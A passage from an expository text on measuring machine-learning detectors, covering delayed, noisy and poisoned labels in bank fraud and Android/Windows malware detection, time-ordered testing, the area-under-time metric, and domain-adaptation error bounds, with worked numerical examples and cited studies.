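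Banks discover much card fraud sooner than that. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a real system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The system blocked 1% of the defrauded cards within an hour, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. A bank may therefore learn of most card fraud fairly quickly but still wait months for the remaining labels.

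Suppose thieves make 2,000 fraudulent payments in a month. The model catches 1,200, which investigators confirm at once, and misses 800. When the bank audits the model, victims have reported only 150 of the missed payments. The bank therefore measures a recall of 89%, because the model caught 1,200 of the 1,350 frauds it knows about, while the true recall is 60%.

If r is the true recall and q is the share of missed frauds that victims have reported, then

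measured recall = r / (r + (1 − r) · q)

The measured recall falls towards the true one as reports come in:

| Missed frauds reported | Measured recall |
|---|---|
| 150 of 800 | 88.9% |
| 400 of 800 | 75.0% |
| 640 of 800 | 65.2% |
| 800 of 800 | 60.0% |

Delay can also make a failing model appear to improve. Suppose thieves find a weakness in the model the next month, and it catches only 800 of 2,000 frauds. At that month's audit, victims have again reported 18.75% of the missed frauds, or 225 cases, so the measured recall is 78%. By then, victims have reported 640 of the frauds missed in the first month, which lowers the first month's measured recall to 65%. A chart of the two months would show recall rising from 65% to 78%, although true recall fell from 60% to 40%.

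The bank can avoid this mistake by comparing the months at the same age, which gives 89% and 78%. It can also estimate the missing reports. If victims have usually reported 18.75% of missed frauds by audit day, 225 reports imply 1,200 missed frauds and a recall of 40%. But this correction depends on victims reporting at the usual speed. If the new fraud is harder to notice and only 112 victims have reported it, the same calculation gives about 600 missed frauds and a recall of 57%.

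Late labels can also make precision look too low. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a check of 20 accounts that a detection system had flagged. All 20 had been deactivated, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. Many of the accounts were banned in later fraud cases, so an audit on the day of the flag would have counted them as false alarms.

Whether the estimate of recall or of precision is wrong depends on which frauds are labelled first. In the audit example, measured recall is too high because investigators check flagged payments long before most victims complain. Suppose instead that the bank runs the model without acting on its flags. The model flags 1,500 payments, including 1,200 of the 2,000 frauds, and victims have so far reported a quarter of the flagged frauds and a quarter of the unflagged ones. The bank then knows of 300 flagged frauds and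 200 unflagged ones, which gives the correct recall of 60%. But its measured precision is 300 out of 1,500, or 20%, when the true precision is 80%.

If the bank retrains on recent data and treats every undisputed payment as legitimate, it will train the next model to accept the newest frauds, because victims haven't reported them yet. Waiting six months for better labels avoids this, but the model then learns only about frauds at least six months old.

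Malware researchers face similar delays. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that new files can wait in long queues for a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious programs to see what they do, and human analysts are even scarcer.

### Antivirus verdicts that change

Researchers who need labels for hundreds of thousands of files often use VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with about 70 antivirus engines. The site reports each engine's verdict but leaves users to combine the verdicts into a single label. Most researchers choose a threshold and treat a file as malicious if at least that many engines flag it.

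Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of these, 104 relied on a single snapshot of the verdicts and 50 treated one detection as enough to call a file malicious.

Zhu and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for 396 days to see how much the verdicts change. All the files were new to the site, and about half had at least one detection on the first day. The 65 engines in the analysis changed their verdicts 2.6 million times. About two-thirds of these changes coincided with an update to the engine, but in 15% of them the same version of an engine returned a different verdict the next day.

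The effect on the final label depended heavily on the threshold:

| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Always clean | Always malicious | Label changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |

With a threshold of one, a single engine's error changes the label. More than half of all changes were errors of this kind that soon reversed. Zhu and colleagues found that scanning a file on three consecutive days was enough to identify them.

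Requiring two engines to agree made the labels much more stable, but a stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that some groups of engines were strongly correlated, so two detections may not be independent. They also made 120 new malicious files by disguising four known ransomware programs, and tested the engines on these and 236 harmless programs. For ordinary harmless programs, any threshold between 2 and 15 engines worked well. When the harmless programs were disguised with the same tools, it was hard to get a precision above 90% without missing half of the malware. This test was small and covered only ransomware, but it shows that many engines can make the same mistake.

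Later datasets also contain revised labels. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled 3.2 million files and waited at least 30 days before accepting any as clean. They found 6,315 files that no antivirus engine had flagged at first but that at least five apparently unrelated engines later flagged as malicious. With first-day labels, correctly flagging one of these files would have counted as an error.

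Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier that had an AUC of 0.997 on the main test set. When they replaced the malware in that set with the 6,315 files, the AUC fell to 0.954, which means that the share of malicious and clean pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 3 to 46 in 1,000. The 6,315 files include only malware that every engine had missed, so they are unusually difficult, and the lower AUC doesn't estimate performance on malware in general. But a test set that mislabels such files as clean leaves out some of the hardest malware.

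Even after a 30-day wait, a malicious file that no engine has recognised enters the dataset as clean. Some types of malware may remain hard to detect for longer. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) found that certain malware families had consistently lower detection scores even when they were common in its data.

More detailed labels are also unstable. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* found that the family names automatic systems assign to Android malware change over time, which can bias research that relies on them.

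### How a threshold decides what counts as malware

Any threshold creates borderline cases. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) studied 259,230 Android apps from a large public archive, counting an app as clean if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malicious if four or more did. The researchers excluded apps flagged by one to three engines, about 9% of the archive, reasoning that including them could disadvantage a classifier designed with a different threshold in mind.

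Removing apps with disputed labels from test data makes comparisons between classifiers fairer, but it can make all of them look more accurate than they would be in use. A phone's security software must also classify the apps that antivirus companies disagree about. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise researchers never to remove cases with uncertain labels from test data.

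Researchers can keep the cases with uncertain labels and report a range for accuracy. Suppose 900 of 10,000 apps have uncertain labels, and a classifier is right about 98% of the other 9,100, or 8,918 apps. Its accuracy over all 10,000 is between 89.2%, if it is wrong about every uncertain app, and 98.2%, if it is right about them all.

The threshold also changes the apparent amount of malware. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps and labelled them by the same rule as Kan and colleagues. At a threshold of four, 369,906 apps count as malicious and 638,475 as clean. Raising the threshold to ten removes 58% of the malicious apps but none of the clean ones, which lowers the base rate of malware from 37% to 20%.

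Haque and colleagues tested how much this choice affects a classifier's score. They built ten datasets with the same clean apps but different malware, which exactly four engines had flagged in the first dataset, exactly five in the second, and so on up to thirteen. When tested on apps from the same period as its training data, one standard method had an F1 score between 0.81 and 0.86 on nine of the datasets, and 0.69 on the one whose malware had exactly twelve detections. Haque and colleagues concluded that the choice of threshold had little effect on average.

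Their result suggests that a modest change of threshold may not matter much when comparing methods. It can't show that the labels are correct, because the same engines supplied the labels for both training and testing. If all the engines wrongly label a popular app malicious, a classifier that learns to repeat the mistake will score higher.

### Mistaken labels and changed definitions

A label can change because the old one was wrong or because people have changed their minds about what the label should cover. If a bank marks a payment as legitimate and later learns that a thief made it, the old label was wrong, and the bank should correct it and recalculate the model's score.

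Suppose the bank has counted only payments made by thieves as fraud, and decides to include payments that criminals trick customers into making. If its model catches 1,800 of 2,000 frauds of the original kind but only 50 of 500 scams, its recall falls from 90% to 74% on the day the definition changes. Neither the model nor the thieves' methods have changed. The old labels were correct under the old definition, but to compare the model's performance over time, the bank has to relabel its old payments under the new one or report the two kinds of fraud separately.

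Antivirus data rarely show which kind of change has occurred. When Haque and colleagues checked their malicious apps against newer verdicts, 2,985 of them, or 0.8%, now counted as clean. The share was 5.2% for apps from 2017 and 3.2% for 2018, but only 0.05% for 2019. Antivirus companies may have corrected old mistakes or become more tolerant of some unwanted behaviour, such as aggressive advertising, and either change would reduce the number of detections.

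The meaning of a detection threshold can also change when no engine revises its verdict. VirusTotal adds and removes engines, and it added nine and dropped four during the measurements by Zhu and colleagues. *Maat* (2020) points out that such changes affect any rule based on a fixed number of detections. Four detections out of 55 engines show broader agreement than four out of 75. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) examines why the performance of these rules fluctuates, but concludes that they can label apps accurately if researchers use them well.

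### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

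For applicants with recorded features x, the bank can estimate

P(default | x, approved)

but to judge a model that would approve different people, it needs

P(default | x)

The two are equal only if approved and refused applicants with the same records are equally likely to default. That may not be true if loan officers know something that isn't in the records. For example, an officer who hears that an applicant is about to lose their job may refuse the loan without recording why.

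Suppose the bank approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and wants to test a new model on all 1,000. The model would approve 650 of them, including 550 who received loans and 100 who were refused. Of the 550, 22 defaulted. The new model's default rate would be 3.4% if all 100 refused applicants would have repaid, and 18.8% if none would have. The bank can't narrow this range from its records without an assumption about the people it refused.

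Lakkaraju and colleagues got around the problem in some cases with a method they called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose one loan officer approves 90 of every 100 applicants and another approves 60. The bank takes the lenient officer's 90 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 30 with the highest predicted risk under the model. It then compares the default rate among the remaining 60 with that of the stricter officer's 60 borrowers. The comparison is reasonable if the bank assigns applications to officers at random and the model would also have refused most of the ten applicants that the lenient officer refused. The method can't test a model that would approve more than 90% of applicants.

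Blocked payments also lack outcomes, because a payment that never went through has no victim. A bank may count each block as a success unless the customer complains, but this can overstate the model's precision. In the payment example from the first section, the model flagged 11,780 payments, of which 1,800 were fraudulent and 9,980 were legitimate. If the bank blocks them all and 30% of the honest customers complain, it will count 8,786 of the blocks as correct and measure precision at 74.6%, when the true figure is 15.3%.

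The bank can get many of these labels by contacting the customer, which it can't do for a loan that was never made. It can also let through a few randomly chosen payments that it would otherwise block and observe the outcomes, as covered in a later section.

### Investigators who check what the model flags

A bank's investigators usually check payments that the model has flagged. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system in which the model raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, and investigators label each payment after checking it. The model being tested therefore determines which payments are checked first.

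Suppose thieves commit 1,000 frauds with stolen card numbers and 1,000 by breaking into customers' accounts. The model flags 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and investigators confirm every flagged case. Their labels contain 900 card frauds and 100 account frauds, although the two are equally common. A new model trained on these labels may flag even fewer account frauds, leaving fewer still in the next set of labels.

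The investigators' labels also can't show what the model missed. They cover only payments that the model flagged, so its measured recall on them is always 100%.

Customers' complaints provide some of the missing labels, but they arrive later. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements. It describes how Dal Pozzolo and colleagues combined these delayed labels with investigators' feedback in their work on credit-card fraud. The feedback is recent but scarce, and it covers only payments that looked risky. The delayed labels also cover ordinary payments, but they describe the fraud of days or weeks ago. If the bank put both into one training set, the huge number of older payments would swamp the few hundred recent alerts.

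Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, and combined their scores:

score = w · (feedback score) + (1 − w) · (delayed score)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, controls how much the recent alerts count. They found that combining two separate classifiers this way gave more precise alerts than training one classifier on all the labels. With more precise alerts, investigators waste less time on honest customers.

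The method makes better use of the labels a bank has, but it doesn't reveal frauds that neither investigators nor customers have noticed. Precision among the alerts can also improve while the model misses an entire type of fraud. The bank could use some of its daily investigations to check payments that don't have high risk scores. Those investigations would find less fraud that day, but their labels would help the bank discover what the model is missing.

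### False and poisoned labels

Customers sometimes dispute payments they made, to get their money back while keeping the goods. If the bank believes them, it labels the payments as fraud. Suppose its records contain 2,000 real frauds, of which the model catches 1,800, and 200 false disputes, of which it flags two. The measured recall is 1,802 out of 2,200, or 82%, instead of 90%, because the 198 genuine payments that the model correctly accepted are counted as missed frauds. If the bank trains its next model on these labels, that model may start blocking honest customers who buy the same things.

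Even random mistakes can have a large effect when fraud is rare. If a share ρ of all labels is wrong, and the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors, a model with true accuracy a has

measured accuracy = a · (1 − ρ) + (1 − a) · ρ

In the payment example, a is 98.98%. If 1% of the labels are wrong, measured accuracy falls only to 98.0%, but measured recall falls from 90% to 16%. The bank's records then contain 9,980 legitimate payments labeled as fraud (1% of 998,000), five times the number of real frauds. The model rightly accepts almost all of these payments, and each one it accepts counts as a missed fraud.

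Label errors are often not random. Haque and colleagues warn that even a few errors can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy if they are concentrated among similar cases. Ambiguous apps, for example, are harder both to label and to classify.

An attacker who poisons the labels can choose where to put the errors, like the fraud ring in the first section that sent money between its own accounts. Suppose a bank has records of 200 late-night payments to a certain kind of shop, half of them fraudulent, and it blocks any type of payment with a fraud rate above 20%. If the ring adds 900 undisputed payments of this type, the recorded fraud rate falls from 50% to 9%, and the next model will let such payments through. The added payments are less than 0.1% of the million the bank handles each month, too few to visibly affect the model's overall accuracy.

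A model can corrupt its own labels even without an attacker. To avoid the cost of labelling, some developers treat a model's confident predictions as the truth and train on them. Alam and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself this way. When other researchers later tested it with a realistic proportion of malware, its performance dropped suddenly and severely because it had been learning from its own mistakes, which Alam and colleagues call "self-poisoning".

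Alam and colleagues' method, ADAPT, requires different levels of confidence for malicious and clean files, because malware changes faster and the model's predictions about it are less confident. ADAPT outperformed competing methods on five malware datasets, but the researchers needed true labels to show this. A developer who has only the model's predictions can't tell whether the model is adapting to new malware or becoming less accurate.

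Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand where possible, for instance by investigating false alarms or a random sample of cases. For training, developers can use methods that tolerate some wrong labels, or try to find and remove the wrong ones. But removing doubtful cases from the test set would bring back the problem with borderline apps, because the score would no longer cover the cases hardest to judge.

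### When more data would help

Collecting more payments reduces the effect of chance, but chance causes few of these errors. In the first audit example, a bank with ten times as many payments would have 12,000 confirmed frauds and 1,500 reported misses, and would still measure a recall of 89%. The bank needs later information about the payments it already has, and even that won't reveal frauds that victims never notice.

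To predict what would have happened to the applicants it refused, the bank would need outcomes for similar people who received loans, perhaps from a more lenient officer or another lender. More data on the kind of applicant it already approves wouldn't help.

Extra training data helps against random label errors, as long as most of the labels for each kind of payment are correct. It helps less against a fraud ring that can add more payments of its own as the bank's records grow. If antivirus companies disagree about whether an app with aggressive advertising is malware, scanning more apps won't settle the question, because someone has to decide what the detector is supposed to stop.

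## Testing in time order: what malware detection shows

Old malware is useful for testing because its labels have had years to settle. Archives also record when each program appeared, so researchers can train a detector on one year's programs, test it on later ones and measure how quickly it gets worse. Many researchers have instead split programs from all years at random into training and test sets, which makes detectors look much better than they would be in use.

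### How random splitting leaks the future

Malware authors often release many slightly altered versions of one program, a group that researchers call a family. A detector trained on one member of a family will usually recognise the others.

In ten-fold cross-validation, developers test on each tenth of the data after training on the rest. If a malicious app in the test part has one relative in the archive, there is about a 90% chance that the relative is in the training data. With two relatives, the chance that at least one is there is about 99%. The detector therefore trains on close relatives of nearly all the malware it will be tested on, including relatives that appeared years after the test app. In real use, a detector has seen no examples of families that first appear after its training.

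Even malware from known families gets harder to recognise over time. *AndroTruth* (2025) tests methods for sorting Android malware into families, using a dataset built from experts' technical reports. The methods did substantially worse when trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones than in random five-fold cross-validation, even though every family in the test data was also in the training data.

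Some archives also contain the same app several times under different names. Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Graphs*, warn that such copies can inflate the scores of detectors tested on older datasets. A random split may put one copy in the training data and another in the test data, so the detector can classify the test copy correctly just by having memorized the training copy.

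According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), random and time-ordered splits "answer different questions". A random split still helps developers check for overfitting, because it estimates how well a detector would do on more programs from the same mix of years. But someone who wants to install the detector needs to know how well it will do on next year's programs.

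### Three conditions for a realistic test

The first version of *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) set out three conditions for a realistic test, and the extended version (Kan and colleagues) kept them.

- Every training program must be older than every test program. If s is any program in the training set and s′ any program in the test set, then time(s) < time(s′).
- Within each test period, such as a month, the clean and malicious programs must come from the same dates.
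- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share that the detector would meet in use.

The second condition prevents a detector from learning the wrong distinction. Suppose all the malware in a dataset dates from 2014 and all the clean apps from 2017. A detector could separate them by checking whether an app uses functions that Android introduced in 2016, without learning anything about malicious behaviour.

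The third condition matters because precision depends on the base rate. Kan and colleagues estimated that about 10% of Android apps were malicious, based on sources whose estimates mostly ranged from 6% to 10%. In one experiment, they trained two detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on later apps. Both had an F1 score of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious. When the researchers removed clean apps until 90% of the test set was malicious, the scores rose to 0.80 and 0.84, although the detectors were the same and the test was still in time order.

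This condition doesn't restrict the training data. Developers can train on a higher share of malware to catch more of it, but this also causes more false alarms.

The three conditions do not cover when the labels were assigned. A developer who finished training a detector in December 2014 would have had only early antivirus verdicts on that month's apps, and some of those verdicts would later change. Researchers who repeat the exercise years later use settled labels, so even a test that meets all three conditions trains the detector on some information that the developer could not have had.

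### What happened to two Android detectors

Kan and colleagues applied these conditions to their 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of which were malicious. They tested Drebin, which adds up weighted features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives F1 scores for four ways of splitting the data into training and test sets, both with 10% malware.

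| Test | Where the apps come from | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | Training and test apps come from all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Past and future mixed | Test apps come from both before and after the training period | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Mismatched dates | Test malware is newer than training malware, but clean and malicious apps come from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
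| Time order | Training apps come from 2014 and test apps from later years | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The second test breaks the first condition, because the detector was trained on later versions of some of the old malware. The third test breaks the second condition. Mismatched dates gave Drebin a lower score than the realistic test did, but in the 2019 study they raised the scores of both detectors tested. A shortcut based on dates can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on whether it still works on the test apps.

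Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.47. Under cross-validation, Drebin trained on nine-tenths of the apps from five years, about four times as many as when it trained on 2014 alone. A larger training set would probably have improved its score even if it had included no apps newer than those being tested.

DeepDrebin's score of 0.36 may also be too low. Elsewhere, Kan and colleagues report that DeepDrebin missed 13,180 malicious apps and raised 4,711 false alarms between 2015 and 2018. With roughly 20,000 malicious apps in the test data, those errors imply an F1 score of about 0.44. The same calculation for Drebin gives about 0.46, close to the reported 0.47. Either way, both detectors missed more than half of the malware.

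### Measuring decay with the area under time

A single score for four years doesn't show when a detector failed. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed calculating a score for each month and summarising the series by the area under time (AUT). For a measure f, such as the F1 score, over N periods:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [ f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1}) ] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

where f(x_k) is the score in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. A perfect detector has an AUT of 1.

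Suppose a detector's F1 scores over four months are 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, and the AUT is the average of those three numbers, 0.58. The ordinary average of the four scores is slightly higher, 0.60, because AUT gives the first and last months half as much weight as the others.

AUT ignores the direction of change. A detector that improved from 0.40 to 0.90 through the same scores in reverse would also have an AUT of 0.58, but its owner would have much less reason to replace it. It helps to calculate AUT over shorter periods as well, as Kan and colleagues did:

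| Test period | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Most of the decline happened in the first two years, and it was uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and then fell to 0.14 in the last quarter. A company that tested Drebin only in the third quarter of 2018 might have thought the decline had ended.

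The length of the test also affected which detector looked best. In the 2019 study, whose data ended in 2016, the neural network seemed to age better, with an AUT of 0.64 compared with 0.58 for Drebin. Over the longer period the two were almost level, and Kan and colleagues withdrew the general claim.

A third detector, MaMaDroid, had the best published result of the three but the worst when tested in time order with a realistic share of malware. Its developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues tested it on data with 10% malware and measured 0.83 under cross-validation and 0.32 in time order.

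### How much retraining helps

Developers can slow the decay by retraining. When Kan and colleagues retrained both detectors every month on all the apps that had appeared so far, the AUT over four years rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, each still below its cross-validation score.

Retraining this way requires labels for 201,490 apps, or about 140 a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 a day by hand. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps with the least certain classifications, around 40 apps a month, raised the AUT to 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin. The first few labels therefore raised the AUT far more per label than the later ones did.

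Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, combined this approach with automatic labels for the programs the detector was most confident about. On both Android and Windows malware, the combination performed about as well as retraining on a full set of labels, while cutting manual labelling by up to 90%. They added analysts' labels first so that the detector had partly adapted to recent malware before it labelled programs itself, which lowers the risk that it will train on its own mistakes.

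### Weaker drift in Windows and PDF files

Kan and colleagues found much less decay outside Android. A detector trained on three months of Windows programs from 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the following 21 months. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks in 2012. Kan and colleagues suggest that Android apps change faster because the operating system and app market do, while PDF files have kept much the same structure.

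Neither result can be compared directly with the Android results. Ten weeks may be too short for much to change. In the Windows data, a program counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, which probably left out malware that was hard to recognise. However, the Windows detector did noticeably worse from January 2018, partly because that year's files were deliberately chosen to include more elusive malware.

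Detector performance also declined mildly on more recent Windows malware. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested several detectors on files that first appeared between June 2023 and December 2024. A model based on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows files, had an F1 score of 0.948 in the first four months and 0.905 in the last seven.

### Android malware up to 2025

Drebin dates from 2014, so its failure might be weak evidence about newer methods. Two recent benchmarks extend the test to 2025 and include several types of model. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. In *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues trained theirs on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from 2014 and later years. The table gives F1 scores for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Static features come from an app's files and don't require running it. The combined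 features add a map of which functions call each other and records of what the app does when it runs.

| Benchmark | Close to training | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues, static features | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Kamol and colleagues, static features | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Kamol and colleagues, combined features | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The detectors failed mainly by missing malware. In Haque and colleagues' test, LightGBM missed 1.7% of malicious apps from close to the training period, 51% of those from 2016–2017 and 64% of those from 2018–2025. The share of clean apps it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a company that judged the detector by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

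Most of the average scores for later periods have standard deviations of 24 to 32 percentage points across years and repeated runs. Both datasets also contain a higher share of malware than a phone user would encounter, which tends to raise F1 scores. Haque and colleagues' score close to training also benefits from their choice of test months. They held back December 2013 and December 2014, so the detector had already trained on most of 2014 when they tested it on December 2013.

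Kamol and colleagues concluded that decay doesn't increase steadily with time, because some detectors did better in 2018–2025 than in 2016–2017. The rise from 0.40 to 0.48 in the table is weak evidence of this, because they reported only the best way of combining the features for each model and period, so the two scores may come from different versions of the detector. With static features alone, all six types of model had lower F1 scores in the later period, but all six had a higher AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of malware. Together with Drebin's partial recovery in 2018, this suggests that extending the decline from a detector's first two years isn't a safe way to predict its accuracy in the fifth.

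Attackers caused only part of the change. Kamol and colleagues compared the features of each year's apps with those from 2013 and found that clean apps had changed more than malicious ones, especially in how their functions call each other. They attribute this to changes in Android and in the way developers write apps. A detector can therefore go out of date even if malware authors do nothing new.

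Large language models may offer a way to avoid retraining. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that run an app and examine its behaviour, without training on labelled malware. The accuracy of one conventional detector, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. The agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, although they caught only about 77% of the malware among the 2021 apps.

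The comparison may favour the agents, because the text used to train their language model probably included security reports about malware from 2017 to 2021. If so, the agents could draw on published accounts of the malware they were tested on, while the conventional detectors had only earlier malware to learn from. A fairer test would use only malware that appeared after the language model's training ended.

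### When the dates are wrong

A time-ordered test also needs reliable dates. Windows programs contain a timestamp that is supposed to show when the developer compiled them, but anyone can change it. If a malware author in 2024 stamps a program with a date in 2013, a researcher who trusts the stamp will put the program in the training data for a test on programs from 2020.

In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared these timestamps with the dates on which 2.9 million files first reached VirusTotal, the scanning website. The dates often disagreed, at about the same rate for clean and malicious files. Clean files can have odd timestamps because, for example, some developers replace the date with a fixed marker so that compiling the same code twice produces identical files.

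Raff and Kapoor then tried to use machine learning to estimate when files first appeared. Their models could spot many implausible timestamps, but none could put the files in a useful order. Researchers therefore still depend on first-seen dates from services such as VirusTotal, which some researchers cannot access. Those dates can also be late, since a program may circulate for months before anyone submits it.

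Kan and colleagues had less trouble with Android. They checked the dates of 25,000 apps against VirusTotal's records and found that they always matched.

### How common the faults are

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from ten years of leading security conferences for ten common faults. Two researchers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. When in doubt, they chose the more lenient verdict.

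| Fault | Papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias: the data don't represent the real problem | 90% |
| Data snooping: the model trains with information it wouldn't have in practice | 73% |
| Unsuitable threat model, performance measure or laboratory-only test | More than 50% for each |

Every paper had at least three of the ten faults, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances found. Data snooping includes mixing past and future data, choosing features using the test set, and removing awkward cases based on the whole dataset. The 73% is therefore not the share of papers that split their data at random.

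Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers to cover a range of topics, so the percentages may not hold for security research in general. Four of the researchers also worked on *TESSERACT* and may have been especially alert to these problems. The team asked the papers' authors for their views, and 49 of 135 replied. On average, these authors agreed with 63% of the findings and thought their own papers had 2.8 of the faults.

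The review doesn't show how much each fault changed a paper's results, but Arp and colleagues measured the effect of one in a separate experiment. Many Android datasets take most of their clean apps from Google Play and most of their malware from Chinese app stores. Drebin caught 96% of the malware on data like this, but 85% when all the apps came from Google Play. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, a change that a reader could easily have overlooked. The web address of Google Play was one of the five features Drebin relied on most to recognise clean apps, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

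Newer research has similar problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security papers that use or study large language models, found data leakage in more than 20% of them. The papers discussed only about 16% of the faults it identified.

### Attackers who have not met the detector

Even a perfect time-ordered test cannot show how malware writers would react to a new detector. Those who wrote malware between 2015 and 2018 were trying to get past the antivirus products and app-store checks of those years, and they had no reason to study a copy of DeepDrebin on a researcher's computer. The test data therefore reflect only their reactions to earlier detectors.

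Suppose a new detector flags apps that contact an unknown server within a minute of installation, and that 80% of malware did this each year from 2015 to 2018 because no security product checked for it. A time-ordered test would show 80% recall in all four years. If a large app store then adopted the detector, malware authors could add a two-minute wait, and recall might fall close to zero within weeks.

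The replay is more misleading for detectors that use newer methods. The archive already contains many attempts to hide the signs that earlier products looked for, so if a detector uses the same signs, its measured decay is a reasonable guide to how it will decay in use. A detector that relies on signs no product has used before may look more durable than it is, because the archive contains few attempts to hide them. This is a reason for caution about new methods that seem to resist drift, including combined features and AI agents.

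Kan and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as a worst case of concept drift and leave it as an open problem. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a detector designed to adapt to drift and found that keeping up with drift does not in itself make a detector resistant to evasion.

Time-ordered tests are better at ruling detectors out than at showing that they will work. The detector Drebin missed most of the malware from 2015 to 2018, even though the malware writers were probably trying to evade other products. It would be unlikely to do better against people who were studying it.

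## Estimating accuracy after deployment

Once its model is running, the bank sees every new payment but has few labels, because fraud takes time to discover and blocked payments have no outcome. The bank can compare new payments with old ones at almost no cost, but finding out which new ones are fraudulent costs money, and with blocked payments it can mean letting some fraud through.

### How far the error can rise

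Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in a new environment. Let S be the distribution of the test data and T the distribution of the new data. For any model h from a chosen class of models,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates on the two distributions. The distance d(S, T) depends only on the inputs. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the inputs from S and some share of those from T, and d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the error on S plus the error on T of the single model that does best on both together.

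The proof compares h with that best joint model, h*. The error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the share of T on which the two models disagree. That share is at most ½ · d(S, T) larger than the share of S on which they disagree, which is at most the sum of their errors on S. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The bank can estimate ε_S(h) from its old labelled payments. It can estimate the distance from unlabelled payments, by training a second classifier to tell old ones from new ones. The more accurate this classifier is, the greater the distance. But λ depends on the correct labels of the new payments. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a similar term in all the main bounds, and notes that measuring it usually requires some labelled data from the target environment.

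Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small in the cases they had in mind, such as moving a spam filter to a new user who mostly agrees with earlier users about what spam is. Thieves can make it large. For example, a bank might see only two kinds of payment, A and B, which are equally common every month. Last month every A was fraudulent and every B was legitimate, and the model learned to classify them without error. This month thieves use B and honest customers use A. The mix of inputs hasn't changed, so the distance is zero, but the model is now wrong about every payment. Any label a model gives to A or B is right for one month and wrong for the other, so its error rates for the two months always add up to 1. That makes λ equal to 1, and the whole rise in error comes from this term, which the bank can't measure.

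The bound is also loose, because estimating the distance from a finite sample adds a margin that grows with the flexibility of the class of models. For a linear rule with 50 features and a million unlabelled payments from each month, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 15 percentage points. The old error rate is 1.02%, so even if the measured distance and λ were both zero, the bank could guarantee an accuracy of only about 84%, which is below the 99.8% accuracy of a model that never flags anything.

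### Why unlabelled data aren't enough

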